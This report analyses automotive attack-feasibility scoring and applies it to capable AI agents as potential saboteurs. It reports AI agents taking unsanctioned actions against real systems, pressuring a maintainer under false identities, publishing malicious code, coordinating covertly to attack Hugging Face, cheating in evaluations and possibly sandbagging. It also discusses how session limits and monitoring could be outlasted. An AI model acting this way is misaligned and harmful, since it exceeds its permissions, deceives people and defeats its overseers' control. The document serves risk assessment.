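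An automated tool also applies a fixed rule for combining steps. DefenseWeaver takes the highest score on each factor along a path, so three consecutive steps of one month each count as one month of work. Like EVITA's AND rule, this rates a chain of equally hard steps as easier than it is. ThreatSurf, another automated tool, assumes that any hardware attack to extract firmware or keys from a security module requires bespoke equipment and has a difficult window of opportunity. According to Breier and Hou, these attacks therefore get a very low feasibility rating however well or badly the module is built.

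### Agreement with HEAVENS

In Röttgermann and colleagues' comparison with HEAVENS, the two methods agreed on 189 of 256 combinations. The comparison involved no analysts and no attacks, and because elapsed time was calculated from the other four factors, both methods worked from the same inputs. They would therefore tend to agree whether or not those inputs were right.

Fixing elapsed time in this way removes a large source of variation. Under the point values that Breier and Hou give, elapsed time can add from 0 to 19 points. The other four factors total less than 25 points in 204 of their 256 combinations, and in those cases the choice of elapsed time can change the rating. Röttgermann and colleagues follow HEAVENS in treating time as secondary, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

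The reported counts also do not follow from the rules printed in the paper. For example, an attack that needs multiple experts and strictly confidential knowledge, with unlimited access and standard equipment, gets 8 + 11 = 19 points, plus 9.5 for time. The total of 28.5 is rated very low. HEAVENS gives the same attack 3 + 3 = 6, which the paper translates as medium. The two ratings are two classes apart, but the paper reports no difference larger than one. HEAVENS also rates all 71 combinations with a HEAVENS score of 7 or 8 as low, while the points method rates them all very low. These alone exceed the 67 disagreements reported. The paper may contain a misprint or describe its calculation incompletely, but until that is resolved, the 189 matches are weak evidence even that the formulas agree.

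Röttgermann and colleagues expect different experts to choose different inputs, and say that no numerical counting system can deal with that. Some analysts rate each attack path by two methods, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) does for attacks that start from a car's Bluetooth interface. This can show that the two ratings differ, but not which one is right.

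### Do the scores predict attacks?

Consistent ratings could still be wrong, and one way to check them is to compare them with real attacks. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for the reprogramming of engine control modules, which car and truck owners pay for to gain power or disable emission controls. The attack-vector method gives this attack a low feasibility rating because it requires physical access, but it happens often, according to an industry report cited in the paper.

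Their framework corrects the rating with data from Twitter. A program collects posts, starting from hashtags such as #dpfdelete (removing a diesel particulate filter), and ranks each kind of attack by views, interactions and popularity. It then adjusts the weights of the attack vectors, but only for attacks that the car's owner approves. For thefts and other attacks by outsiders, it keeps the standard's weights, because few people advertise those on social media. The result depends on the period chosen. For engine reprogramming, physical attacks ranked highest when all posts were included, but local attacks through the diagnostic port ranked highest when only recent posts were.

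Oberti and colleagues overstate the problem by describing the standard's weights as fixed, since the tables in Annex G are examples that a company may replace. Their case is still a real failure of the attack-vector method, which was wrong about the effort required as well as how often attacks would happen. An owner with unlimited access who buys a finished device might need a day, some proficiency (3 points) and specialised equipment (4 points), which totals 7 points, or high feasibility.

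The Twitter correction has its own weakness, which is that popularity and effort are different things. A difficult modification that many truck owners want would attract many posts, and the framework would raise its feasibility although it had become no easier. Their other proposal, a financial model, keeps the two further apart. The number of sales at which a seller of tampering devices breaks even is

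B = F × n / (p − v)

where F is the fixed cost of developing the device, n the number of competing sellers, p the price and v the cost of each unit. If development costs €60,000, the price is €400 and each unit costs €100, a single seller breaks even after 200 sales. If 50,000 vehicles are on the market and 4 percent of their owners would buy, there are 2,000 customers and the business pays. A defence that raised the development cost to €900,000 would push the break-even point to 3,000 sales, and a seller would have no reason to start. This brings in the number of customers and what they will pay, for which the five factors have no entry.

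Software security has far more data than the car industry, because researchers publish CVSS scores for thousands of flaws and network sensors record attempts to exploit them. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST compared both systems' scores from October 2023 with the exploitation that sensors recorded over the following 30 days.

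| Rule for deciding what to fix | Share of all flaws selected | Share of exploited flaws among those selected | Share of all exploited flaws that the rule catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |

These figures imply that attackers exploited about 2.8 percent of all the flaws in that month, 4.0 percent of those with a high CVSS score and 1.2 percent of the rest. Flaws with a high score were more than three times as likely to be exploited, but about 96 percent of them had no observed exploitation. EPSS selected far fewer flaws, and most of those were exploited, but it missed more of the exploited flaws than CVSS did.

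The comparison is somewhat unfair to CVSS here, because the base score combines ease of attack with impact and its designers meant it to measure severity. EPSS draws on signs of attackers' interest, such as published exploit code, and can do so because there is a long record of past exploitation to learn from. FIRST released a fourth version of EPSS in March 2025, so the 2023 figures don't describe its current performance. Carmakers have no comparable record of exploitation, and Kamtam and colleagues tried to get around this by simulation.

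### Effort and frequency

A score can forecast attacks badly and still measure effort well, because the number of attacks depends on more than effort. Roughly,

attacks per year = people able to attack × share of them who try × attempts each

A feasibility score can correctly rank two attacks by difficulty and still give the wrong order if it is used to predict how often they happen. Suppose 10,000 people could disable the wipers of a certain car, and one of them does so once a year. Suppose only 100 people could copy its key, but half of them do so once a year. Copying the key may be much harder, yet it happens 50 times a year and disabling the wipers happens once.

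Safe ratings work on the same principle. UL, an American testing company, certifies safes as TL-15 or TL-30, depending on whether they withstand 15 or 30 minutes of work by testers with specified tools. A TL-30 safe in a jeweller's shop may attract more burglars than a TL-15 safe in a school office, but that doesn't count against its rating. It would count against the rating if a burglar opened the safe in five minutes with the same tools.

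Feasibility scores would need a similar test. Independent teams could attack the same control unit while someone records the time, skill and equipment they use. Engineers could then compare these records with a score written down beforehand. Penetration tests already supply some of this evidence. Yang and colleagues report that testers confirmed 11 attack paths found by DefenseWeaver, which the carmakers and suppliers then fixed. But Yang and colleagues recommend such tests for scenarios with a risk value of at least 3. A carmaker that follows this advice will discover when an attack is harder than it was rated, but will rarely discover when one is easier.

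Observed attacks can be used to test which route takes less effort when the attackers and their goal stay the same. Truck owners who want an engine reprogrammed choose a route only by its cost and trouble. If they moved from opening the unit to using the diagnostic port, as the recent posts suggest, that had probably become the easier route. Oberti and colleagues attribute the shift to better techniques for bypassing the protection.

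Even an accurate total does not show what kind of effort an attack takes. Schröder and Breier, whom Breier and Hou cite, used several indicators to measure the effort of attacking machine-learning models in automated driving, and concluded that a single value cannot express it. An attack that takes a layman more than six months (19 points) and one that takes several experts a day with strictly confidential information (8 + 11 = 19 points) are both rated medium, though different people would attempt them and different defences would stop them.

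### Finding an attack and repeating it

The largest drop in the electromagnetic example, from 27 points to 11, occurs when someone publishes the method. Smart-card evaluators score attacks before and after publication separately, as identification and exploitation. They then add the two scores, which suits a certificate for a finished product, but the separate scores are more useful to a carmaker with a million similar cars on the road. The identification score indicates how long the first attack may take to appear, and the exploitation score indicates how difficult each later one will be.

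With the single score of ISO/SAE 21434, publishing an attack can change its risk value. For a severe impact, the electromagnetic attack has a risk value of 2 the day before publication and 5 the day after. Equipment is not a great obstacle to people who want to repeat the attack. Breier and Hou estimate that tools for disturbing a chip's voltage cost tens of US dollars, and tools for electromagnetic pulses a few hundred. An AI system that could work out the procedure itself would lower the rating's points for time much as publication does.

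Two attacks on remote car keys show that developing an attack can take far more effort than repeating it. In 2008, researchers measured the power consumption of devices that used KeeLoq, a remote locking system, and needed ten measurements to clone a transmitter. Once they had the manufacturer's key, they could clone a remote control from two overheard radio messages. In 2016, researchers used standard tools to read the software of control units from one group of carmakers through the programming interface, and found master keys in it. After that, they needed only one overheard signal. In both cases the first step required hardware in a laboratory, while the later thefts required only a radio receiver near the victim. An engineer who rated the path very low because it starts with physical access would be rating only the first step, which one person has to do once.

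Breier and Hou also want engineers to assume that a control unit cannot resist a physical attack until there is evidence that it can. In their example, a supplier provides a summary of tests showing that a security module does not leak its keys through its power consumption. With that summary, the attack scores 27 points and has a risk value of 2. Without it, the attack scores 8 points and has a risk value of 5. A description of the countermeasures is not enough. Breier and Hou cite a cipher whose parity check, meant to detect single altered bits, was ineffective against lasers, which usually flip several neighbouring bits. Certification for functional safety is not enough either, since researchers have induced faults in microcontrollers certified to ASIL D, whose duplicated processors are meant to catch random errors.

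This makes the rating more stable, because it depends less on what an engineer imagines about attackers. The rating also costs more, and the added requirements may lead carmakers to test hardware that would have withstood attack anyway. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on automotive components between 2008 and 2025. The attack-vector and CVSS methods would have rated all ten very low. Assuming each attack had at least a major impact, Breier and Hou's rules would have required test results in eight cases and documented evidence in the other two.

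This result is limited because all ten attacks succeeded. The sample can reveal attacks that the rules would have missed, but not how often the rules lead to unnecessary tests. Success also does not prove that every very low rating was wrong. In one of the ten studies, researchers needed about three days and 300,000 attempts to extract an instrument cluster's software, and some of the other attacks may have been hard enough to deserve a low rating. The very low rating is plainly wrong for the attacks that used standard programming tools and an open interface, which the points method scores at 3 or 4.

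## Scoring a capable AI on the five factors

The points table for attack potential assumes an attacker who starts with nothing and has to find the time, learn or hire the skills, obtain the documents, reach the target and buy the tools. An AI system that a company has deployed already has skills from its training, and the company may give it the documents, access and tools. To rate the harm it could do if it were misaligned, an engineer has to decide what counts as effort for an AI attacker. Test results from 2026 help in scoring time and expertise, but the other three factors depend mostly on how the company has set up the system.

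### Elapsed time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can often do tasks that take a person 12 hours, but it may need more or less time itself. Points for elapsed time depend on how long the attacker takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this directly in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take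 over the hardest of these networks, and its GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6. In the points table, 15.4 hours scores 0 and 42.6 hours scores 1.

For longer attacks, horizons are the best available guide, but they are imprecise for the strongest models. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as "nearly saturated". According to Cotra, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At eight working hours a day, that is between less than a day (0 points) and just over eight days (4 points).

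Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from the news site The Information that put the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The six-month class adds 17 points to a human attacker's score. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, or 26 working weeks. If the trend continued, models would reach that length after 4.7 doublings, or about 17 months.

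Horizons may overstate what models can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35 percent of those of four to eight hours. Both shares fall short of the one half that METR's criterion requires, so the horizon for this work would be a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. The agents' success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

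An attack on a control system probably falls between METR's tasks and OpenAI's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models have improved most on tasks where a computer can check the result, because developers can train them on such tasks. It is easy to check whether an attack has caused a blackout, but staying unnoticed until then takes judgement, where models are weaker. In METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

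### Expertise

AISI tests individual hacking skills with security puzzles at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now solves them in 73 percent of attempts. The Decoder gives slightly different results from AISI, with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

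A real attack also requires many steps in sequence, which the ranges test. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a second range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, AISI starts the model inside a small network that nobody defends. The third and hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

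| Range | Model | Runs in which the model reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

These samples are small. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate below 78 percent would succeed every time in fewer than 1 in 20 such series.

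Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network also had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, and it lacked the real users and cloud services that most companies have. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, but it does not think the test proves that a model could evade a capable security team.

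An engineer can score these results in two ways. According to Help Net Security, the Astra models drew on protocol analysis, operating systems and cryptography, so a human attempt might need several experts, which scores 8. The score stays at 8 for every attacker if it measures what the attack requires, but a model that already has the skills scores 0 if it measures how hard the attack is for that model. The second method leaves little room for intermediate values. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and the two Astra models always did, so a given model either has enough expertise for the attack or cannot carry it out.

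### What the company supplies

An AI agent that maintains a company's software reads the design documents and source code as part of its job, so it gets confidential information without extra effort. This can change a feasibility rating substantially. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026) found that a car attack that needs no confidential design data scores 13 points lower than a comparable one that needs it, which raises its feasibility from low to high.

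Withholding a document adds points only if the agent cannot work out its contents some other way. Similarly, for cars, Breier and Hou rate knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from a spare unit. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the spare unit would be the source code. However, an agent that has the information it needs can still fail. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a test of four models, none of them among the strongest, on 1,148 simulated networks. Even with richer information about the task, the best model failed on nearly half of them. The one-hour limit on each run may partly explain this, since the Astra models needed far longer for Zero Energy.

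For an AI agent, the window of opportunity depends on its permissions and how long it is in use. The closest of Breier and Hou's attacker profiles is someone who can already run code in the car remotely, and they rate that attacker's window by what the network lets the attacker reach. An agent with standing permission to change live systems has unlimited access and scores 0.

A company can narrow the window by ending each session after a set time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and Engadget reports that its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An eight-hour limit would therefore have stopped most of its runs, but not all. The limit would help less if the agent could leave notes or software for its next session.

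An agent's actual access may also differ from its documented permissions. In Zero Energy, a configuration error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier incident in which agents with internet access for a cyber evaluation used it to act against real systems in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran.

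For an AI agent, equipment means software tools and computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and cost $168. The fastest run cost about $50. These prices are in the same range as those of the tools for disturbing a chip, which Breier and Hou rate as specialised equipment (4 points). But the agent's employer pays for the computing power.

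Only a tight spending cap could make computing power an obstacle again. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A median run on Zero Energy, at $168, would be 7 percent of that, and a company might not notice it in its bill. A cap low enough to prevent such a run might also keep the agent from doing its ordinary work.

### An agent at a power company

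Suppose an AI agent maintains a power company's software and could use that position to cause a blackout whose impact would be severe under ISO/SAE 21434. The table compares the agent with an outside team of human attackers, using the points from Breier and Hou. The levels are assumptions for illustration. Cooling Tower is the AISI test closest to this case, and the best model there succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

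| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside human team | 17 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 46 | Very low | 2 |
| Agent as deployed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |
| Agent without access to live systems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| The same, without confidential documents | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 18 | Medium | 4 |
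| The same, without specialised tools | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 22 | Low | 3 |

The human team needs up to six months, several kinds of expert, confidential information, specialised equipment and access that is hard to get. Its 46 points give a risk value of 2, which a company that acts only on values of 3 or more would accept. That would be a mistake if the agent can cause the same blackout in a week with what it already has. The human score understates the danger because it includes obstacles that the company has removed for the agent.

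Scoring the agent by what the attack requires of it corrects this, but safeguards then hardly change the rating. Taking away the agent's access to live systems, probably the most important precaution the company could take, raises the total from 1 to 11. The rating stays at high because that class extends to 13 points. The window scores at most 10, so an attack can leave the class only if the other four factors add at least 4 points between them.

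The last two rows show that the scale can still separate some cases. If the agent also loses access to the confidential documents, the rating drops to medium, and without specialised tools it drops to low. But an agent cannot maintain software whose documentation it may not read, so a company that wants the work done will often be limited to the first three rows. The 7 points for knowledge also disappear if the agent can work out the documents' contents from the code.

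Breier and Hou's dominance test, which compares two attack paths factor by factor, gives a similar result without assigning points. The agent's path dominates the human team's path both before and after the company removes the agent's access. After the removal, both paths have a difficult window of opportunity, but the agent needs less on every other factor. If a company hardened its systems only against outsiders, it would leave the agent's easier path unchanged.

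The same problem arises with human employees. An engineer who maintains the control software has the skills, documents, access and tools, and would also score about 1. Companies do not rate every such engineer as a risk of 5, because they vet their staff, divide up responsibilities and expect almost nobody to want a blackout. The feasibility rating includes none of these considerations, for employees or for an AI.

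### Repairing the scale

One fix is to add levels to the window of opportunity factor. A company could give 14 points if one person has to approve each change to live systems, 20 if two people in separate teams do, and 25 if there is no connection at all. Adding the agent's one point for time would give totals of 15 (medium), 21 (low) and 26 (very low), so each stricter safeguard would lower the rating by one class.

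These values are not based on evidence, since they are chosen to produce the right classes. A second approver who signs whatever the first has signed doesn't make the agent's task any harder, but would still earn the company 6 points. The finer levels would also make the rating depend almost entirely on one factor, the one that analysts in the car industry interpret least consistently. The company could find better values by running the agent against each safeguard in a copy of its systems and counting how often the agent gets through.

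A second repair comes from EVITA's table, which gave an infinite value when an attacker had no window at all. The feasibility rating for an agent without access would then drop straight from high to very low, and the risk value from 5 to 2. This is right if the agent really has no access, but a team of specialists can be wrong about that, as with the configuration error in Zero Energy. If there may be such an error, the company should also score the path that goes through it. The easiest path sets the rating, so the blackout would be rated high again. An infinite value is therefore only as reliable as the test that confirmed the isolation, and a company could refuse to award it until someone has carried out that test, as Breier and Hou do for hardware.

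Scoring an attack separately for finding it and repeating it helps less here than with human attackers, whose two scores can differ greatly. The power company's agent would score 1 for finding the attack and 0 or 1 for repeating it, and both mean high feasibility. Separate scores still help in planning how to catch an attack. While a model is searching for a method, for 15 or 42 hours in the case of Zero Energy, it may leave traces that monitoring can pick up, but another copy with the finished method might need only minutes.

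A more thorough change would replace the points with measured rates of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) rejects attack trees for this purpose because a tree for one supposedly typical network misses how differently AI helps attackers in different networks. It works instead from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and considers the chance of success at each step. Since an attacker has to succeed at all of them, the chances multiply:

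P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. In Cooling Tower, the model completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which corresponds to an average of about 84 percent per step. If the operators added a barrier that the model got past half the time, its overall chance of success would fall from 30 to 15 percent, but its points total, whether 1 or 11, would not change.

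To measure these rates, AI developers need a realistic copy of the target, and they have to repeat the work for every new model. The results are more likely to be too low than too high. AISI regards its figures as a minimum, because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance might raise them. A misaligned AI might also fail a test on purpose.

### One model, many copies

The effort an attack takes can stand in for its probability only if attackers differ from one another. A stronger defence might cut the number of people who can break into a system from 100 to 10, but against 100 copies of one AI model, it would leave either all of them able to break in or none. Zero Energy, for example, stopped every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol but none of the completed runs by the Astra models.

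Copies matter most when a model succeeds some of the time. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At the Cooling Tower success rate of 30 percent per copy, at least one of four copies succeeds in 76 percent of cases, and at least one of 16 in 99.7 percent. If the true rate were only 7 percent, at least one of 16 copies would still succeed in 69 percent of cases. Running this many copies at once is ordinary. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

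Independence is a strong assumption, since copies of one model may share blind spots. But all ten attempts at Cooling Tower faced the same network, so some of the variation between them must have come from the model's own choices, and more attempts would have helped.

Having many copies also gives the company more chances to notice an attempt. Suppose the copies try one after another, and the company notices half of the failed attempts and shuts down every copy as soon as it notices one. Each attempt then has a 30 percent chance of success and a 35 percent chance of ending the series. The chance that any copy succeeds before the shutdown is at most 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46 percent, however many copies there are. If the company notices nine failures in ten, the chance falls to about 32 percent, barely above the 30 percent for a single attempt. Monitoring with a collective shutdown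 can therefore cancel most of the advantage of having many copies, but the points table has no entry for the chance of being noticed.

Some scarcity remains, because someone has to run the copies. A company decides how many agents it runs and can switch them off. Outside the company, the most capable models are scarce only for a while. AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to become freely available during 2027.

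### AI help for people who attack cars

Freely available models would also change the ratings for human attackers, who could use them to develop attacks on cars. In *Prerequisites for Vulnerability Management in Automotive Cybersecurity in the AI Era*, a blog post from the security company VicOne, Yamamoto argues that AI is beginning to lower the cost of developing attacks while fixes for cars still take time. VicOne has a commercial interest in the claim, and the post gives no feasibility ratings. There seems to be no published study that rescores a car's attack paths for attackers with AI help.

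The electromagnetic pulse attack illustrates what such a study might find. If help from AI cut the first attacker's work from six months to one, the total would fall from 27 points to 14 and the rating would rise from very low to medium. If a proficient person could then do the expert's work, the total would be 11 and the rating high. For a severe impact, the risk value would rise from 2 to 4 and then to 5. The attacker would still need a laboratory and specialised equipment, so AI may speed up this kind of attack less than one done entirely in software.

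Carmakers would still have ratings on file from before such a change. Breier and Hou name three events after which a carmaker should reconsider a decision about a hardware attack: a change in the design or in the attackers it considers, a newly identified secret or security check, and the publication of an attack on the same family of components. They do not list the release of a more capable AI model. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. For cars that stay on the road for more than a decade, carmakers would need to rate attack paths again several times after the sale.

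Carmakers could use AI for this work too. Repeating an analysis with DefenseWeaver, the program by Yang and colleagues, should take little effort. But the program is guided by experts' past ratings, and if those experts had in mind human attackers without AI help, the new ratings would repeat their assumptions about how many months an attack takes.

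## Willingness to attack, which feasibility leaves out

The power company's agent would get a risk value of 5 even if it never attempted a blackout, because attack feasibility covers only how easy an attack is. EVITA's engineers left motive out of their ratings too. They assumed that someone will carry out any possible attack that offers even a small benefit. This assumption is reasonable when there are many possible attackers, but it may not be for a single AI model whose aims nobody knows.

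### Many attackers or one model

Henniger and colleagues make this assumption "to be on the safe side". They name two kinds of motive for attacking a car. Some attackers want an advantage, such as stolen data, priority in traffic or a way to avoid liability for an accident, and others want to harm people. Both motives may be rare, but a large population is likely to include someone who has one. The formula for the chance that at least one of N copies of a model succeeds also gives the chance that at least one of N people tries an attack, if p is each person's chance of being willing and people decide independently. Suppose one person in 100,000 is willing. If a million people could carry out an easy attack, the chance that at least one tries is above 99.99 percent. If only 100 people could carry out a hard attack, the chance is 0.1 percent. EVITA's assumption is therefore realistic for easy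 attacks and very cautious for hard ones. For human attackers, a points total also partly reflects willingness, because fewer people can carry out a hard attack and a smaller group is less likely to include someone willing.

This does not carry over to an AI model, because its copies share their training and may share their aims. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting to cause a blackout. The chance that at least one wants to is about 1 percent, and the other 99 would probably try to stop it. Suppose instead that 100 copies of one model do the work, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that training made the model want to cause a blackout. The chance of sabotage is then 0.01 percent, but if it happens, all 100 copies are saboteurs. The expected number of saboteurs is 0.01 in both cases.

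A model's willingness can also vary from run to run, depending on the task, the instructions and chance. Each run is then like another person in EVITA's population. If a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000 and does 1,000 tasks a day, the chance of at least one attempt is nearly 10 percent on a given day and 95 percent within 30 days. When willingness varies this way, EVITA's assumption also holds for a single model, as long as it does enough tasks.

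### Ability alone, or ability and propensity

AI control researchers, who plan for an adversary, would rate only a system's ability to attack. After an incident in July 2026, AISI took a similar position on its own tests. Its *Incident Report* recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and argues that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". One argument for this position is that safeguards designed for a willing attacker also work if the system turns out to be harmless, while safeguards that rely on trust fail if the trust is misplaced. Another is that developers can unintentionally change a model's willingness to attack through further training or a new instruction, so a rating based on it could quickly go out of date.

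The other position is that the rating should include propensity, which is how often a system attempts a harmful act when it can. Without it, every sufficiently capable system gets the top rating, though most may never attempt serious harm. A company with ten such agents could not tell from the ratings which one to watch most closely. Training a model to behave well would also not improve its rating, because such training doesn't change its skills, access or tools.

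Evidence suggests that propensity and ability are separate. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as pursuing a task's goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, but how often they tried did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI infers that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of the tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

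The choice between the two positions depends largely on whether anyone can measure a system's propensity to attack in the situations that matter. If developers can, a rating that ignores propensity wastes effort on harmless systems, but if they can't, a low propensity estimate gives false reassurance.

### Attempt rates measured in 2026

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a difficult hacking challenge and ran it 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence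 of resulting harm.

These figures imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. OpenAI points out that the task named the networks in scope but nobody told the agents how they could use the internet.

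AISI then built a simulation to measure this behaviour on a larger scale, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target gets from someone else. The simulation had 100 scenarios, with five runs of each. In each scenario, the model faced a hard hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no attack reached a real system. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios than the others. The rates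 may be too low, because some runs ended while the model was still on an earlier stage of the attack.

Anthropic made a similar measurement after four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Anthropic recreated this incident as an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope.

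| Test | Model | Runs with a harmful or unsanctioned attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| AISI, live internet | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Anthropic, simulation | Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
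| Anthropic, simulation | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The three tests count different acts in different situations, so only rows from the same test are comparable. The differences within each test still support the case for rating propensity. Mythos 5 attempted severe harm more than twice as often as Opus 5, yet the points table would probably give both models the same feasibility rating for any attack both could carry out.

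Instructions can change propensity too. In the ten scenarios that had provoked GPT-6 Astra most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. The added sentence made the attack no harder, so it would not have changed the feasibility rating. But a model may also take an instruction as permission. In the same scenarios, Astra asked to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent treated that reply as approval.

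### Choosing the denominator

The rate at which agents attack depends on which agents the analyst counts, as the largest attack of the year shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a hacking evaluation. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them, or 58 percent, joined the attack. But Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on the test. If it ran 30,000, 2.3 percent of them joined the attack.

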